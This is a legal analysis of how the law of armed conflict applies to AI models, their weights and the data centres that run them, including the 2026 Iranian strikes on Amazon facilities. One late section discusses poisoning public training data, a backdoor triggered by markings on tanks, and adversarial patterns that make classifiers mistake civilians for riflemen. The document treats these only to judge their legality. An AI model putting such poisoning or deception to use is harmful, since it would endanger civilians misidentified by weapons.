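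If weights are property, A needs a better reason to delete the company's weights than the army's. Lovitky's earlier article, *Rules Governing Property Destruction Outside of the Attack and Occupation Contexts* (Lieber Institute, 2024), argues that an army must show imperative necessity only when it destroys something that is not a military objective. Bobenrieth and Watts suggest a stricter reading of that requirement, under which A could delete the traffic model only if it had no other way to gain a similar advantage. The Lieber Institute's *Article 23(g) Imperative Military Necessity Imposes No Higher Standard than Ordinary Military Necessity* rejects any heightened test. Deleting the model merely to cause traffic jams would be hard to justify on either reading. A would have a stronger case if B's army were about to adapt the model to recognise tanks.

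The Hague rule would probably not prevent A from copying either set of weights, because seizure usually means taking exclusive control of property, and the owner of a copied file can still use it.

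## When an AI system or data centre may be targeted

An attacker may aim only at a military objective, whether the weapon is a missile or malware. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object qualifies only if, at the time of the attack, it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Every other object is civilian. The law has no category in between, so calling a data centre "dual-use" doesn't settle whether an enemy may attack it.

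### Effective contribution

An object can contribute to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank contributes by its nature because it is military in itself, and a mountain pass can contribute by its location. "Use" means what the enemy is doing with the object now, and "purpose" means what the enemy intends to do with it later. In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy conclude that a data centre's status will usually depend on its use or expected use, unless it belongs to a military installation.

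The threshold for a data centre's contribution to military action is fairly low. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, the Tallinn Manual's director, accept that a data centre meets it by storing military intelligence, supporting operational planning or powering military AI. A data centre that only stores personnel files on park rangers does not meet it, even if an army employs the rangers. The contribution also has to come from the facility itself, so a contract between its owner and the army is not enough.

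Lawyers disagree about how close an object's link to the fighting must be for it to be a lawful target. Klonowska and Schmitt quote the US Department of Defense's manual, which does not require a "direct" or "proximate" contribution, and an International Law Association study group, which wants a "proximate nexus". This matters for AI because a chip that helps train a model may be many steps away from any strike.

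Klonowska and Schmitt would also require near certainty about future military use. Alcala and Nasu would accept a contract for the equipment's military use as sufficient evidence of the enemy's intent, and they suggest that private servers with the right capabilities might qualify even without one. The two positions on contracts are closer than they seem, because a contract for particular machines is much stronger evidence of how those machines will be used than a company's general dealings with an army. They differ mainly over capability. Almost any large cluster of AI chips could run battlefield simulations, so if capability were enough, most of a country's advanced computing would meet the first condition. Alcala and Nasu themselves warn against presuming that such infrastructure is targetable.

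### Definite military advantage

According to the ICRC's commentary, the second condition excludes attacks whose benefit is only potential or indeterminate. The American manual requires a "concrete and perceptible" advantage, which need not be immediate.

Spare copies make this condition difficult to apply to computing. Alcala and Nasu argue that destroying a server full of military satellite images might not give the required advantage if the enemy keeps the same images elsewhere. The server may then remain a civilian object, which nobody may attack. Klonowska and Schmitt, in Just Security, think the advantage would still be definite but small. On their view, the attack passes this test but may fail the later proportionality assessment, where a small advantage counts against the attacker.

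The better test seems to be what the enemy would lose and for how long. Suppose A deletes the running copy of B's AI system. If B needs six hours to load its spare weights, and A's tanks will cross a river during those hours, the deletion gives A a definite advantage. If another server takes over within seconds, it is hard to say what A has gained.

### When the attacker is unsure

Under Article 52(3), an attacker that is unsure whether a normally civilian object is in military use must presume that it is not. The American manual has required a similar presumption since its 2023 revision. Some doubt is unavoidable in war, and Klonowska and Schmitt would judge how much doubt is tolerable by the value of the target, the chance of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong.

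Outsiders can rarely tell what a particular data centre is processing, because cloud providers move work between machines and sites, as Anne-Marie Buzatu points out in *Bombing Clouds* (2026), a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even the providers may not know. Buzatu argues against ignoring military work in a building that civilians share, because that would overlook a real contribution to the fighting. She also opposes treating every shared data centre as military, because that would abandon the presumption of civilian use in cases of doubt.

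The attacker has a duty to verify the target, so it needs evidence about the particular site. It could try to get that evidence by spying on the data centre's network, which may be the only way to find out which servers run the enemy's model.

### A fielded model and a shared commercial model

B's target-recognition model easily meets the first condition. The army uses it to find targets, and because B built it for that job, it is arguably military by nature as well. A state that does not regard the model's weights as an object can apply the same test to the computers that run them. Whether an attack would also give the required military advantage depends on how quickly B can restore the model.

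A general-purpose commercial model is a harder case because it runs as many copies on many machines, and an attacker has to identify the ones the army uses. Microsoft reserves two groups of data centres for the US Defense Department, while Google describes the Pentagon as using both its ordinary public cloud and separate networks cut off from the internet. The Intercept cites reports that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to speed up airstrikes on Iran. Claude's many civilian users would not by themselves protect a server that was also doing military work.

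If an army has its own copy of a commercial model, the copy that serves the public does not contribute to the army's operations, even though the two files are identical, and the enemy would gain no military advantage by deleting it. If soldiers and civilians send their requests to the same servers, those servers can be military objectives for as long as the military use makes a real contribution to the army's operations.

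Legal scholars also disagree about whether the shared building and its servers are one object or several. Klonowska and Schmitt treat the building and its networked servers as one object, so military use of part of it makes the whole a military objective. The International Law Association's study group describes this as the prevailing view. Alcala and Nasu instead divide a data centre into its buildings, equipment and data, and would assess each separately. The choice may matter little for a bomb, because a fire spreads from one server to the next. It matters more for a cyber operation that can shut down B's servers while leaving the hospital's running. If the hospital's servers are separate objects, A may not target them merely because they are in the same building.

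In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, an article for Opinio Juris, Luke Moffet and Alannah Travers of Queen's University Belfast argue that physical strikes on shared data centres may be indiscriminate, since a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. This is persuasive if the servers are treated in law as separate objects. If the whole building is one military objective, a bomb aimed at it has a specific lawful target, and the harm to civilian tenants becomes a question of proportionality, on which states also differ.

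### A training run and a data centre that has finished its work

B is training the successor to its current model. The army isn't using the new model yet, so A has to rely on the model's purpose rather than its current use. B has commissioned it for the army and plans to field it, which should satisfy even those who require near certainty about future use. The military advantage of an attack depends partly on timing. Delaying a model due next month could affect the fighting, but if the model is two years away, A would be speculating about whether the war will last that long.

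The case for targeting a private company's training run is weaker. If the company has no military customer for its new model, the possibility that B's army will buy it later is too speculative to justify an attack. If the army bought the company's last three models, that is some evidence of future use, but the army could still choose a competitor, so military use is probably not near certain until there is an order or an official plan.

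Training can also count as current use. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a facility might become targetable while it fine-tunes, or further trains, a model already used in military operations, for example to classify objects better. An army that updates its model every week may need the data centre almost as much as an army that runs its model there.

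The Intercept asked Kalpouzos about an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana whose 500,000 chips helped to build Claude. He replied that whether it is a military objective depends on the facts at the moment of attack, not on its past use. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that a data centre does not become a military objective just because it trained a model before the model was deployed. Destroying the data centre would not affect copies of the model already in use elsewhere.

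The building could become a military objective again if B plans to retrain the model there, or if it holds the backup B would need after losing the running copy. Past training at the site might help A show that B plans to retrain there. But B may have moved its next training run elsewhere, so A would also need more recent information.

### Objects that sustain the war effort

The United States understands "military action" more broadly than most states. Its manual covers objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining" capability. The usual example is an oil industry whose exports pay for the war, even if the enemy's military uses none of the oil. Most of the Tallinn experts rejected this position because they thought export income was too remotely connected to the fighting.

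The two views lead to the same result in most cases discussed so far, because those cases involve computers that do military work. The disagreement matters for a data centre that serves only civilian customers but earns a large part of the enemy's income. The majority would call it civilian, but under the American position it could be a target if that income was important enough to the war.

The United States has a lot to lose from its own war-sustaining theory. In the CNN report *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, Goldman (2026) describes AI as economically critical to the United States and the Gulf states, and Iran's attacks on data centres as a cheap way to inflict economic pain. States that reject the war-sustaining theory do not count economic pain as a military advantage, but an enemy of the United States that adopted the theory could at least try to defend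 such strikes using the American argument.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at Israel's allies and at neighbouring states that host American bases. On 1 March, Shahed 136 drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations. Soon afterwards, a drone exploded near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Nobody outside Iran knows whether that drone was aimed at the facility.

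Sources give different dates for these strikes. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* dates all three to Sunday 1 March, whereas Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *In the Line of Fire*, give 2 March, and Moffet and Travers refer to reports from 3 March. The discrepancy probably comes from the timing of AWS's announcements. According to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*, the company said on the Sunday that "objects" had caused a fire at a site in the Emirates, and blamed drones only on the afternoon of 2 March in US Pacific time, when it was already 3 March in the Gulf. The first strikes in the Emirates were therefore on 1 March. The Bahrain damage may have been slightly later.

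The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Two of the three AWS zones in the Emirates went offline. A zone is a group of data centres meant to keep working if another zone fails. People lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, lists the taxi service Careem and two payment companies among the businesses affected.

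On 5 March, US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran in response. SMEX reports that one had links to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the Iranian force that claimed the Amazon strikes. If the Guards were using that site for operations, it could well have been a military objective, but ownership or "links" alone would not show that it was one. Little else is public about either site. Moffet and Travers counted 15 data centres in the city but could not establish which ones the bombs hit.

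On 11 March, Iran's Tasnim news agency published a list of about 30 sites in the region that it called enemy technology infrastructure, including facilities of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Revolutionary Guards announced on 2 April that they had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain, and on 21 July they claimed to have hit it again, this time with cruise missiles. Bahraini, American and Amazon officials had not responded when Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) appeared that day. Goldman later reported that satellite images showed extensive damage.

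AWS acknowledged on 15 September that some of the losses were permanent. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that the company cannot restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the zones in the Emirates. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. The Bahrain data centres had built-in redundancy, but the damage spread across more than one zone and exceeded what they were designed to withstand. An attacker therefore cannot assume that civilian data will survive just because cloud providers normally keep several copies.

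### Iran's reasons and the law

Iranian state television explained the March strikes by citing the centres' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Klonowska and Schmitt, in Just Security, quote a translation in which the aim was "to identify" that role, and object that an attacker must establish what a target does before striking it. The Intercept describes the aim as highlighting the role, which would mean that Iran claimed to know it already. The statement looks worse in the first translation, but under either one Iran needed evidence about these particular sites.

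No such evidence is public. The US military buys cloud services from Amazon, but its rules generally require its data to stay in the United States or on its own premises unless an official authorises otherwise. Klonowska and Schmitt think any military use of the Gulf sites was more likely to involve running AI than storing files, because nearby computers respond faster. They do not know whether the United States or anyone else used the sites for military purposes, and there is no public information on whether the strikes hindered military operations.

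Klonowska and Schmitt leave open whether the strikes were lawful. If no military was using the data centres or almost certain to use them, Iran attacked civilian objects. Moffet and Travers call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes, but find too little information to judge the strikes in Tehran. The lack of public evidence counts against Iran, which chose the targets and has not supported its claim. But it does not prove what Iranian commanders knew or believed, which would matter in a criminal trial, so Klonowska and Schmitt's more cautious conclusion is better supported.

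Iran's later explanations are weaker. It presented the April strike as retaliation for assassinations (China Daily, 2026) and the July strike as retaliation for US attacks on an unfinished nuclear power plant (w.media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, 2026), but retaliation does not turn a civilian object into a military objective. Iran also said in July that Amazon provided cloud services for US military intelligence. That claim is at least relevant to the test, but it concerns the company, not the building. The military advantage of the July strike is also doubtful because, according to Markovic, the whole Bahrain region had gone offline in April. If the site was still out of service in July, Iran would have needed reason to think it would soon resume military work.

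SMEX proposes better protection for data centres, arguing that they should not be lawful targets at all, but Article 52 makes no exception for them. SMEX accepts that data centres could become targets, and wants governments and operators to prevent this by separating military and civilian work.

### AI company staff

Engineers at an AI company are normally civilians, even if the army is a customer, so an enemy may not target them. Under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, they lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Civilians who work in a data centre that is a military objective do not become lawful targets themselves, and the attacker must count their expected deaths and injuries as incidental civilian harm.

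Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, summarise the ICRC's three-part test for direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm an enemy's military operations or capacity, or to injure protected people or damage protected objects. It must have a direct causal link to that harm, or form part of a coordinated operation that causes the harm directly. It must also be designed to support one side against the other.

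Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive adversary might treat employees who refine models used to identify military targets as direct participants in hostilities. The argument is weak for most development work. An engineer who improves a model's general accuracy resembles a worker in a weapons factory, whose product harms the enemy only after other people decide to use it. The ICRC treats such work as building military capacity, not as direct participation.

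It would be different if B's army asked an engineer to adjust the model during a battle so that it could find a particular column of A's tanks, and artillery fired on the results. The engineer's work would be part of a specific operation. A could argue that the engineer was taking a direct part in hostilities, even from an office hundreds of kilometres away. Any loss of protection would last only as long as that participation. The engineer's colleagues in the billing department would remain protected.

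Hickey and colleagues advise companies to tell staff which tasks carry this risk and to publish their limits on military use. This may prevent misunderstandings, but published limits don't change an engineer's legal position, which depends on what the engineer does.

### Servers in neutral states

If the servers are in a neutral country, an attack on them is not lawful merely because they are a military objective. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war makes neutral territory inviolable, so the warring states may not extend their fighting into it. In return, the neutral state must not let them use its territory for certain military purposes.

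Iran bombarded American bases in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, as well as other targets there, including the data centres. The attacks on those other targets started an armed conflict with each country, so neither could rely on neutrality any longer. Klonowska and Schmitt explain in Just Security that strikes on the American bases alone might have raised the question of when a state may attack its enemy on neutral territory.

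Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 reportedly used Microsoft servers in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and run an OpenAI language model, until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. Those servers might have met both conditions of Article 52. But the Netherlands was not a party to the conflict, so Israel's enemies could not lawfully treat a data centre there as they would one in Tel Aviv.

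The 1907 convention does not require a neutral state to stop the warring parties from using public telegraph and telephone cables. The Tallinn experts applied this exception to internet traffic passing through a neutral country. It is much less clear whether it covers a cloud service that stores intelligence and runs models, because such a service does part of the military work rather than only carrying messages. If the exception does not apply, a neutral state that knows about the work may have to end it.

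Suppose State A is at war with State B, which keeps a backup copy of its AI model's weights in a data centre in neutral State C. A should first ask C to stop B from using the data centre. If C will not or cannot, the Tallinn Manual would allow A to take the steps necessary to end a serious breach of neutrality when there is no other timely remedy. Deleting the weights would be easier to defend than bombing the data centre, but A would also have to justify either operation under the UN Charter's rules on the use of force, which protect C separately.

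## Weighing and limiting harm to civilians

Even if B's data centre is a lawful target, A must consider the hospitals and banks that use it. Under the proportionality rule, the civilian harm A should expect must not be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage it anticipates. A must also take feasible precautions to reduce the harm, even if it would not be excessive.

### What counts as harm

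The rule lists three kinds of incidental harm: civilian deaths, civilian injuries and damage to civilian objects. Burnt servers and injured technicians clearly count. So does harm along the way, such as damage to a civilian network that A's malware passes through.

*Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013) reports that its experts did not count inconvenience, irritation, stress or fear as harm to civilians that must be weighed. Klonowska and Schmitt, in Just Security, apply this to the strikes on Amazon's data centres. In their view, Iran did not have to consider that people in Dubai would have trouble reaching their bank accounts, unless this eventually led to physical consequences such as severe hunger.

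Loss of functionality is harder to classify. The Tallinn experts agreed that it can sometimes be damage, but Klonowska and Schmitt still call the question unsettled. The ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality* argues that if the law protects civilian objects from a type of harm in a direct attack, including being disabled, that harm must also count when it is incidental. This seems right for states such as France. If deliberately disabling a bank's servers is an attack on the bank, it would be strange to ignore the same result when the target is a military server nearby. As with deliberate deletion, whether lost civilian files count in themselves depends on whether a state regards data as an object.

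An attacker must also consider indirect harm that it can foresee, such as deaths in a hospital that loses power. CCDCOE notes that one military manual limits the assessment to immediate harm, but most do not. In June 2024, for example, a cyberattack disabled systems that London hospitals needed for diagnosis and treatment, which led to one death and 14 cases of "moderate" harm. Robert Kolb and Margaux Germanier of the University of Geneva describe the attack in the Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* (2025).

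Foreseeable harm is the harm a reasonable commander would expect from the information reasonably available. According to the ICRC, this information should include advice from technical experts. Geairon's *Deciding under algorithms* explains that AI tools can simulate a power cut, estimate how long it will last and identify the hospitals and water pumps it will affect. An attacker with such a tool would find it harder to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. But the results can look more precise than they are, because wartime data often omits improvised repairs and informal supply routes.

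The Tallinn experts disagreed about how to weigh uncertain harm. A minority thought that a lower probability of harm should reduce the military advantage needed to justify the attack. The majority disagreed, holding that an attacker either reasonably expects the harm and must count it in full, or regards it as speculative and leaves it out. This approach stops attackers from discounting harm they expect, but it handles rare disasters badly, because a planner might dismiss as speculative a 5% chance that a shutdown will disable every ambulance dispatcher in a city.

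### What counts as military advantage

The ICRC excludes advantages that are purely political, economic or psychological. So A cannot count embarrassment to B's government or a fall in the share price of the company that built the model. "Concrete" rules out speculative benefits, and "direct" rules out those that are remote or would appear only in the long term.

This last condition matters for training runs. Even if B's training servers were a lawful target because attacking them would delay a model that is a year from use, the benefit of that delay might be too remote to justify much civilian harm.

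A may consider the advantage of an attack as a whole. If a cyber operation blinds an air defence radar while aircraft bomb the same site, the relevant advantage is that of the combined attack. A can likewise count how much a ten-hour failure of B's recognition model would help a river crossing planned for the same night, but it cannot count everything that might help it win the war.

Backups reduce the advantage, but B also needs chips to run a spare copy of the weights. If B's second site has idle chips, the model may be back within minutes. If those chips are busy with other military work, B has to choose between that work and the model. If there are no suitable chips, the spare copy does not help until B finds some.

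### Two views of a shared facility

Klonowska and Schmitt describe two views of facilities that serve both military and civilian users. The United States and Israel treat such a facility as wholly military if its parts cannot be attacked separately. On this view, an attacker that bombs a data centre need not count the destruction of hospitals' servers inside it. The ICRC counts damage to the facility's civilian parts as possible incidental harm, so the attacker would have to consider those servers.

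Kolb and Germanier support the ICRC's view, which they call "internal" proportionality because it covers harm to the civilian side of the target itself. They say the manuals of Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Denmark and the United States treat mixed objects as wholly military. By their account, a commander who takes that position need not assess the harm caused by ending the target's civilian use.

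The two views differ less than this suggests. Klonowska and Schmitt explain that both require an attacker to count foreseeable indirect deaths, injuries and damage. Patients who depend on the servers are not part of the data centre, so A must count their expected deaths under either view. The ICRC cites the American manual when it argues that attackers must consider the consequences of impairing civilian use. The main disagreement is over the civilian servers themselves and the services they provide.

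Kolb and Germanier make a good practical argument for counting those services. They know of only two cyberattacks that could have caused blast-like harm around the target, one on a German steel mill in 2014 and one on an Iranian steel plant in 2022. By contrast, the CyberPeace Institute has counted 510 disruptive cyberattacks on Ukraine and 187 on Russia during their war. These figures don't show how many disruptions harmed anyone, but they suggest that a rule that covered only physical harm outside the target would rarely restrict a cyber operation.

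If A can use malware to reach B's servers alone, the facility is arguably no longer indivisible, and A has a weaker case for treating the whole building as one military object.

### UNIDIR's two data centre scenarios

In their UNIDIR report, Biggio and Kastelic use two scenarios to show how the definitions of "attack" and "data" affect the result. In both, an army uses malware against the control system of a power grid that supplies two data centres. One centre runs military simulations, and the other runs civilian applications and stores social security data. In the first scenario, the army expects fires that could destroy the buildings. In the second, it expects the malware to delete data and stop systems without causing physical damage.

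| Expected result | Attack needs physical harm; data is not an object | Loss of functionality is enough; data is an object |
|---|---|---|
| Fires in both data centres | An attack; damage to civilian buildings and equipment counts, but lost data does not | An attack; lost civilian data and applications also count |
| Deleted data and stopped systems only | Not an attack; constant care and special protections still apply | An attack; proportionality and precautions apply, and lost civilian data counts |

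The definition of data makes some difference in the first scenario, but the fires would probably carry the most weight in the assessment. In the second, whether there is any proportionality assessment depends on both definitions. The Tallinn experts interpreted the duty of constant care as staying alert to the effects on civilians and trying to avoid unnecessary ones. That duty would prohibit the army from erasing social security records for no reason, but it sets no upper limit on the harm if the army has a military reason.

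Biggio and Kastelic pair a narrow definition of attack with a narrow definition of data, and do the same with the broad definitions. But a state could accept that disabling a system is an attack while denying that data is an object. It would then have to assess the second operation for proportionality. The civilian servers that stopped working could count as harm, while the deleted records would matter only through their effects on people.

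### Effects that A cannot control

Some attacks are unlawful regardless of how the harm compares with the advantage. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include those not aimed at a specific military objective and those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Biggio and Kastelic give the example of malware that spreads uncontrollably through military and civilian data.

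Malware is not indiscriminate merely because it spreads. Schmitt discusses malware like Stuxnet, which sought out a particular type of industrial control system. Such malware may reach many civilian computers, but it does not break the rule against indiscriminate attacks if it damages only the intended military equipment. If the attacker expects it to damage a limited number of civilian systems, the attacker has to count that damage under the proportionality rule instead.

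The same reasoning can apply to data poisoning. The Tallinn experts considered an image file on a public website that damages any vulnerable computer that opens it. If the attacker knows that both soldiers and civilians use the site, placing the file there is indiscriminate. A poisoned public collection of vehicle images resembles this case, since A cannot control who will train a model on it. If the images teach models to overlook ambulances, a civilian driver-assistance system could learn the same error. A backdoor that responds only to a special marking on A's tanks would be easier to justify, because civilian models could contain it without malfunctioning. The same concern about indiscriminate harm arises if A corrupts a commercial model that both B's army and the public use.

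The rule on indiscriminate attacks applies only if the poisoning is an attack and its uncontrolled effects include death, injury or damage. Poisoning that only makes a model miscount cars occasionally would not meet these conditions.

Poisoned data is also difficult to recall. An attacker must suspend or cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm will be excessive, and must monitor the attack where feasible. In one of Schmitt's examples, a state has hidden malware in an enemy's military network and discovers, while activating it, that the enemy has just connected its emergency services to that network. The state must stop until it can reassess the harm. A could not stop its attack once strangers had copied its poisoned images. The experts thought planners should examine an attack more closely beforehand if it will be hard to monitor.

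### When A must choose a cyber operation

According to the Tallinn Manual experts, attackers must consider both cyber and physical means, but need not choose an option that gives them less military advantage. If an attacker can disable an enemy AI model for the same ten hours with either malware or a bomb, and the malware would harm fewer civilians, it must use the malware.

Biggio and Kastelic reach a similar result through Article 57(3), which requires an attacker choosing between military objectives that offer a similar advantage to select the one whose attack endangers civilians least. They treat the military data and the building as separate objectives, so an attacker might have to delete the data and leave the building alone. Their argument depends on data being an object. The rule on choosing means applies even if data is not an object, because malware and a bomb can be two ways of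 attacking the same server. That rule is also more useful against states outside the Protocol, since a minority of the Tallinn experts doubted that Article 57(3) was customary law.

A would not have to use malware if it had no access to B's network, or if it needed to stop the servers for months but could expect malware to stop them for only a few hours. A cyber operation is also not always less harmful. The ICRC warns that its effects may spread further because civilian and military networks are closely connected.

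A also has to consider whether a different cyber operation would cause less harm to civilians. Schmitt gives the example of two military servers in a large data centre that mainly serves civilians. Shutting down the whole cooling system would be unlawful if the attacker could shut down only the cooling for the groups of servers containing those two, even if the wider shutdown would pass the proportionality test.

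To make these choices, A needs to know how the network is arranged. Mapping it beforehand may be a feasible precaution, but A need not map it if doing so would reveal the operation and allow B to block it. If A then lacks reliable information about parts of the system, it must attack only the parts it has enough information to treat as lawful targets.

Article 57 also requires an effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. Most of the Tallinn experts applied this rule only where civilians risked death or injury. The hospitals might therefore be entitled to a warning. But B could use the warning to move its model elsewhere, so A could probably justify giving no warning, or only a general one about data centres.

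### What B owed its own civilians

Article 58 requires each side, including B, to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations, to the maximum extent feasible. Rule 121 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies this to cyber attacks. Useful measures include separating military and civilian systems, backing up important civilian data and arranging for quick repairs.

Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that an army should first consider avoiding data centres with civilian users, as South Korea has done by building one for defence. If it needs a commercial provider, it can ask for physically separate facilities, such as the self-contained data centres Amazon makes for the US Defense Department. If separation is impossible, the army can at least keep its systems away from critical civilian data, such as health and banking records.

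Sharing a data centre is not automatically unlawful. Israel argues that commercial cloud companies offer computing power it could not get from government data centres alone. B might make the same argument if it had no other suitable chips, but B would still have to explain why it put its model in a data centre used by hospitals when the provider had others.

Defenders have to do much of the work of protecting civilians before a war starts, and McKenzie and Massingham find it unclear how they should fulfil this duty for digital infrastructure. McKenzie and Massingham favour reading Article 58 to cover more than attacks, whereas most of the Tallinn experts limited the customary duty to attacks. Under the narrower reading, a state that counts an operation as an attack only if it causes physical harm would have no duty under this rule to protect civilian records from simple deletion.

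B's failure to separate its systems would not release A from its own obligations or, by itself, prevent A from attacking. Some of the Tallinn experts thought this failure could be relevant when judging whether A had taken enough precautions. Good precautions by B, which it owes to its civilians anyway, could make an attack easier to justify. If B backs up the hospitals' records and arranges for the hospitals to work without the data centre, A can expect less civilian harm.

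### A computer model for estimating the harm

Armies have methods for estimating the civilian harm from bombs, but the ICRC notes that they publish few details, particularly about cyber operations. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposes a model for attacks on AI systems, in the form of a structured database with logical rules. Planners would use it to record the target and trace how an attack might affect civilians.

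Planners' inputs include the type of AI system, its data and software, its vulnerabilities, its connections to civilian systems, and the method of attack, such as malware, jamming or physical force. They describe the expected harm by its duration, geographical spread, type, severity and probability.

Maathuis and Cools set out two rules. The first flags a risk to civilians if the attack is expected to cause incidental harm and the target's data quality score is no higher than 0.5. The second calls for measures to reduce the harm if its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "Severe".

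The one invented case used to demonstrate the model is a malware attack on an AI system that helps an enemy command its forces. The system shares infrastructure with hospitals and emergency services. Its data quality score is 0.45 because the enemy has labelled its data poorly, which makes it hard to tell civilian and military datasets apart. The probability of severe civilian harm is 0.81. Both rules therefore apply, and the model recommends a measure such as delaying the malware until the civilian systems can be disconnected.

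The demonstration shows that the rules work as written but does not test whether the model predicts harm accurately. Maathuis and Cools supply the scores themselves and do not explain their thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. An attacker may have no reliable way to score the quality of an enemy's data. The suggested delay also raises a practical problem, because the people able to disconnect the civilian systems would probably work for the enemy or its cloud provider.

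The second threshold does not match the law either. An attacker must take feasible precautions even if the probability of severe harm is 0.6. More importantly, the model has a category for military advantage but no rule for weighing it against the harm. Planners could use the model to notice that a hospital depends on the target, but not to determine whether the attack is proportionate.

### Disabling the servers

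Suppose A wants to stop B's current recognition model while A's troops cross a river. B would need ten hours to get the model running at its second site. The figures in the table are made up.

| Expected result | Shut down B's servers only | Shut down the whole data centre | Bomb the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model unavailable | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Delay to the successor model | 4 days | 4 days | 3 months |
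| Civilian deaths | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Hospital systems offline | 0 | 36 hours | 3 weeks |
| Bank services offline | 0 | 2 days | 2 weeks |
| Civilian servers destroyed | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |

If A can shut down B's servers alone, it must choose that option over shutting down the whole data centre, because it gains the same ten hours without harming civilians. A might argue that the bomb offers a greater advantage because it also delays the successor by three months. That argument has some merit if B is about to send the successor to the front. If the successor is a year from use, the delay adds little to the military advantage A may count, and 15 deaths would be very hard to justify.

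Suppose A cannot reach B's servers separately from the hospital and bank systems. A has to weigh three expected deaths, probably of hospital patients, against the benefit of crossing the river unseen. The ICRC would also count the loss of the hospital and bank systems, though the United States would not count the bank customers' inconvenience. A commander could reasonably accept the three deaths if the crossing was likely to decide a major battle. But if B's second site could take over in ten minutes, A would gain almost nothing, and the deaths would be excessive.

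The figures make the choice clearer but do not settle it. No treaty defines "excessive", and Schmitt quotes an earlier manual on air warfare, according to which the test "is not a matter of counting civilian casualties" and comparing them with enemy losses. A would have to weigh lives against hours of military advantage, and states have never agreed on how many civilian deaths a given advantage can justify. They might not want to set a fixed number, since it would ignore that the same ten hours can matter more in one battle than in another.

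Experts also disagree about whether extensive civilian harm can ever be lawful. Most of the Tallinn group thought it could if the military advantage was great enough, while the ICRC's 1987 commentary takes the opposite view. In the *Galić* case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A court would therefore judge A by what A should have expected when deciding to attack. If A reasonably expected three deaths and an unforeseeable generator failure caused forty, the attack could still have been lawful. If A expected forty deaths in return for a ten-minute interruption, the attack would be unlawful even if every patient survived.

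## Deceiving or redirecting an autonomous weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human input. Suppose A tampers with one of B's autonomous drones, and the drone bombs a market instead of A's tanks. Because B launched the drone but A caused the error, it is unclear which of them was legally responsible for checking the target, estimating the harm to civilians and taking precautions. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, warns that if this stays unclear, each side may call the other the attacker, and neither will carry out these duties.

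Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute, is concerned with deceptions that a soldier might never notice. In 2017, researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% certainty from any angle. An army that found a similar pattern for handbags could print it on them and give them away at a market. An enemy weapon might then mistake the shoppers for riflemen.

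### Full and partial control of a weapon

The Oslo Manual, published in 2020, is a restatement by independent experts of the law on several newer technologies. Like the Tallinn Manual, it does not bind states. Under Rule 45, a person who "wrests control of a weapon system" becomes responsible for its later use, to the extent of that control and for as long as it lasts. If one party's hackers take over its enemy's drone and fly it into a fuel depot, that party is responsible for the attack and has the legal duties of an attacker.

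Deceiving a model rarely gives A that much control. Kwik takes three cases of partial control from the manual's commentary. In the first, A knowingly or intentionally makes B's weapon strike a target, or a type of target, that A has chosen. In the second, A intends the weapon to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately. A is responsible for the consequences in both cases. In the third, A does not want indiscriminate strikes but can foresee that its interference will cause them. The commentary treats this as a likely breach of A's duties to take constant care and to protect civilians under its control. Kwik infers that the duties of an attacker then stay with B.

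William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer who contributed to the Tallinn Manual, uses the term "parry" for interference that turns violence away from its intended target without choosing a new one. He does not regard a defender who parries as an attacker, because the defender is not trying to use the munition as its own weapon. His more recent thoughts, in Articles of War's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), are explicitly preliminary. He sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy missile and uses it to cause harm, but he finds it hard to describe merely deflecting the missile as a violent act. He expects the many cases in between to be difficult.

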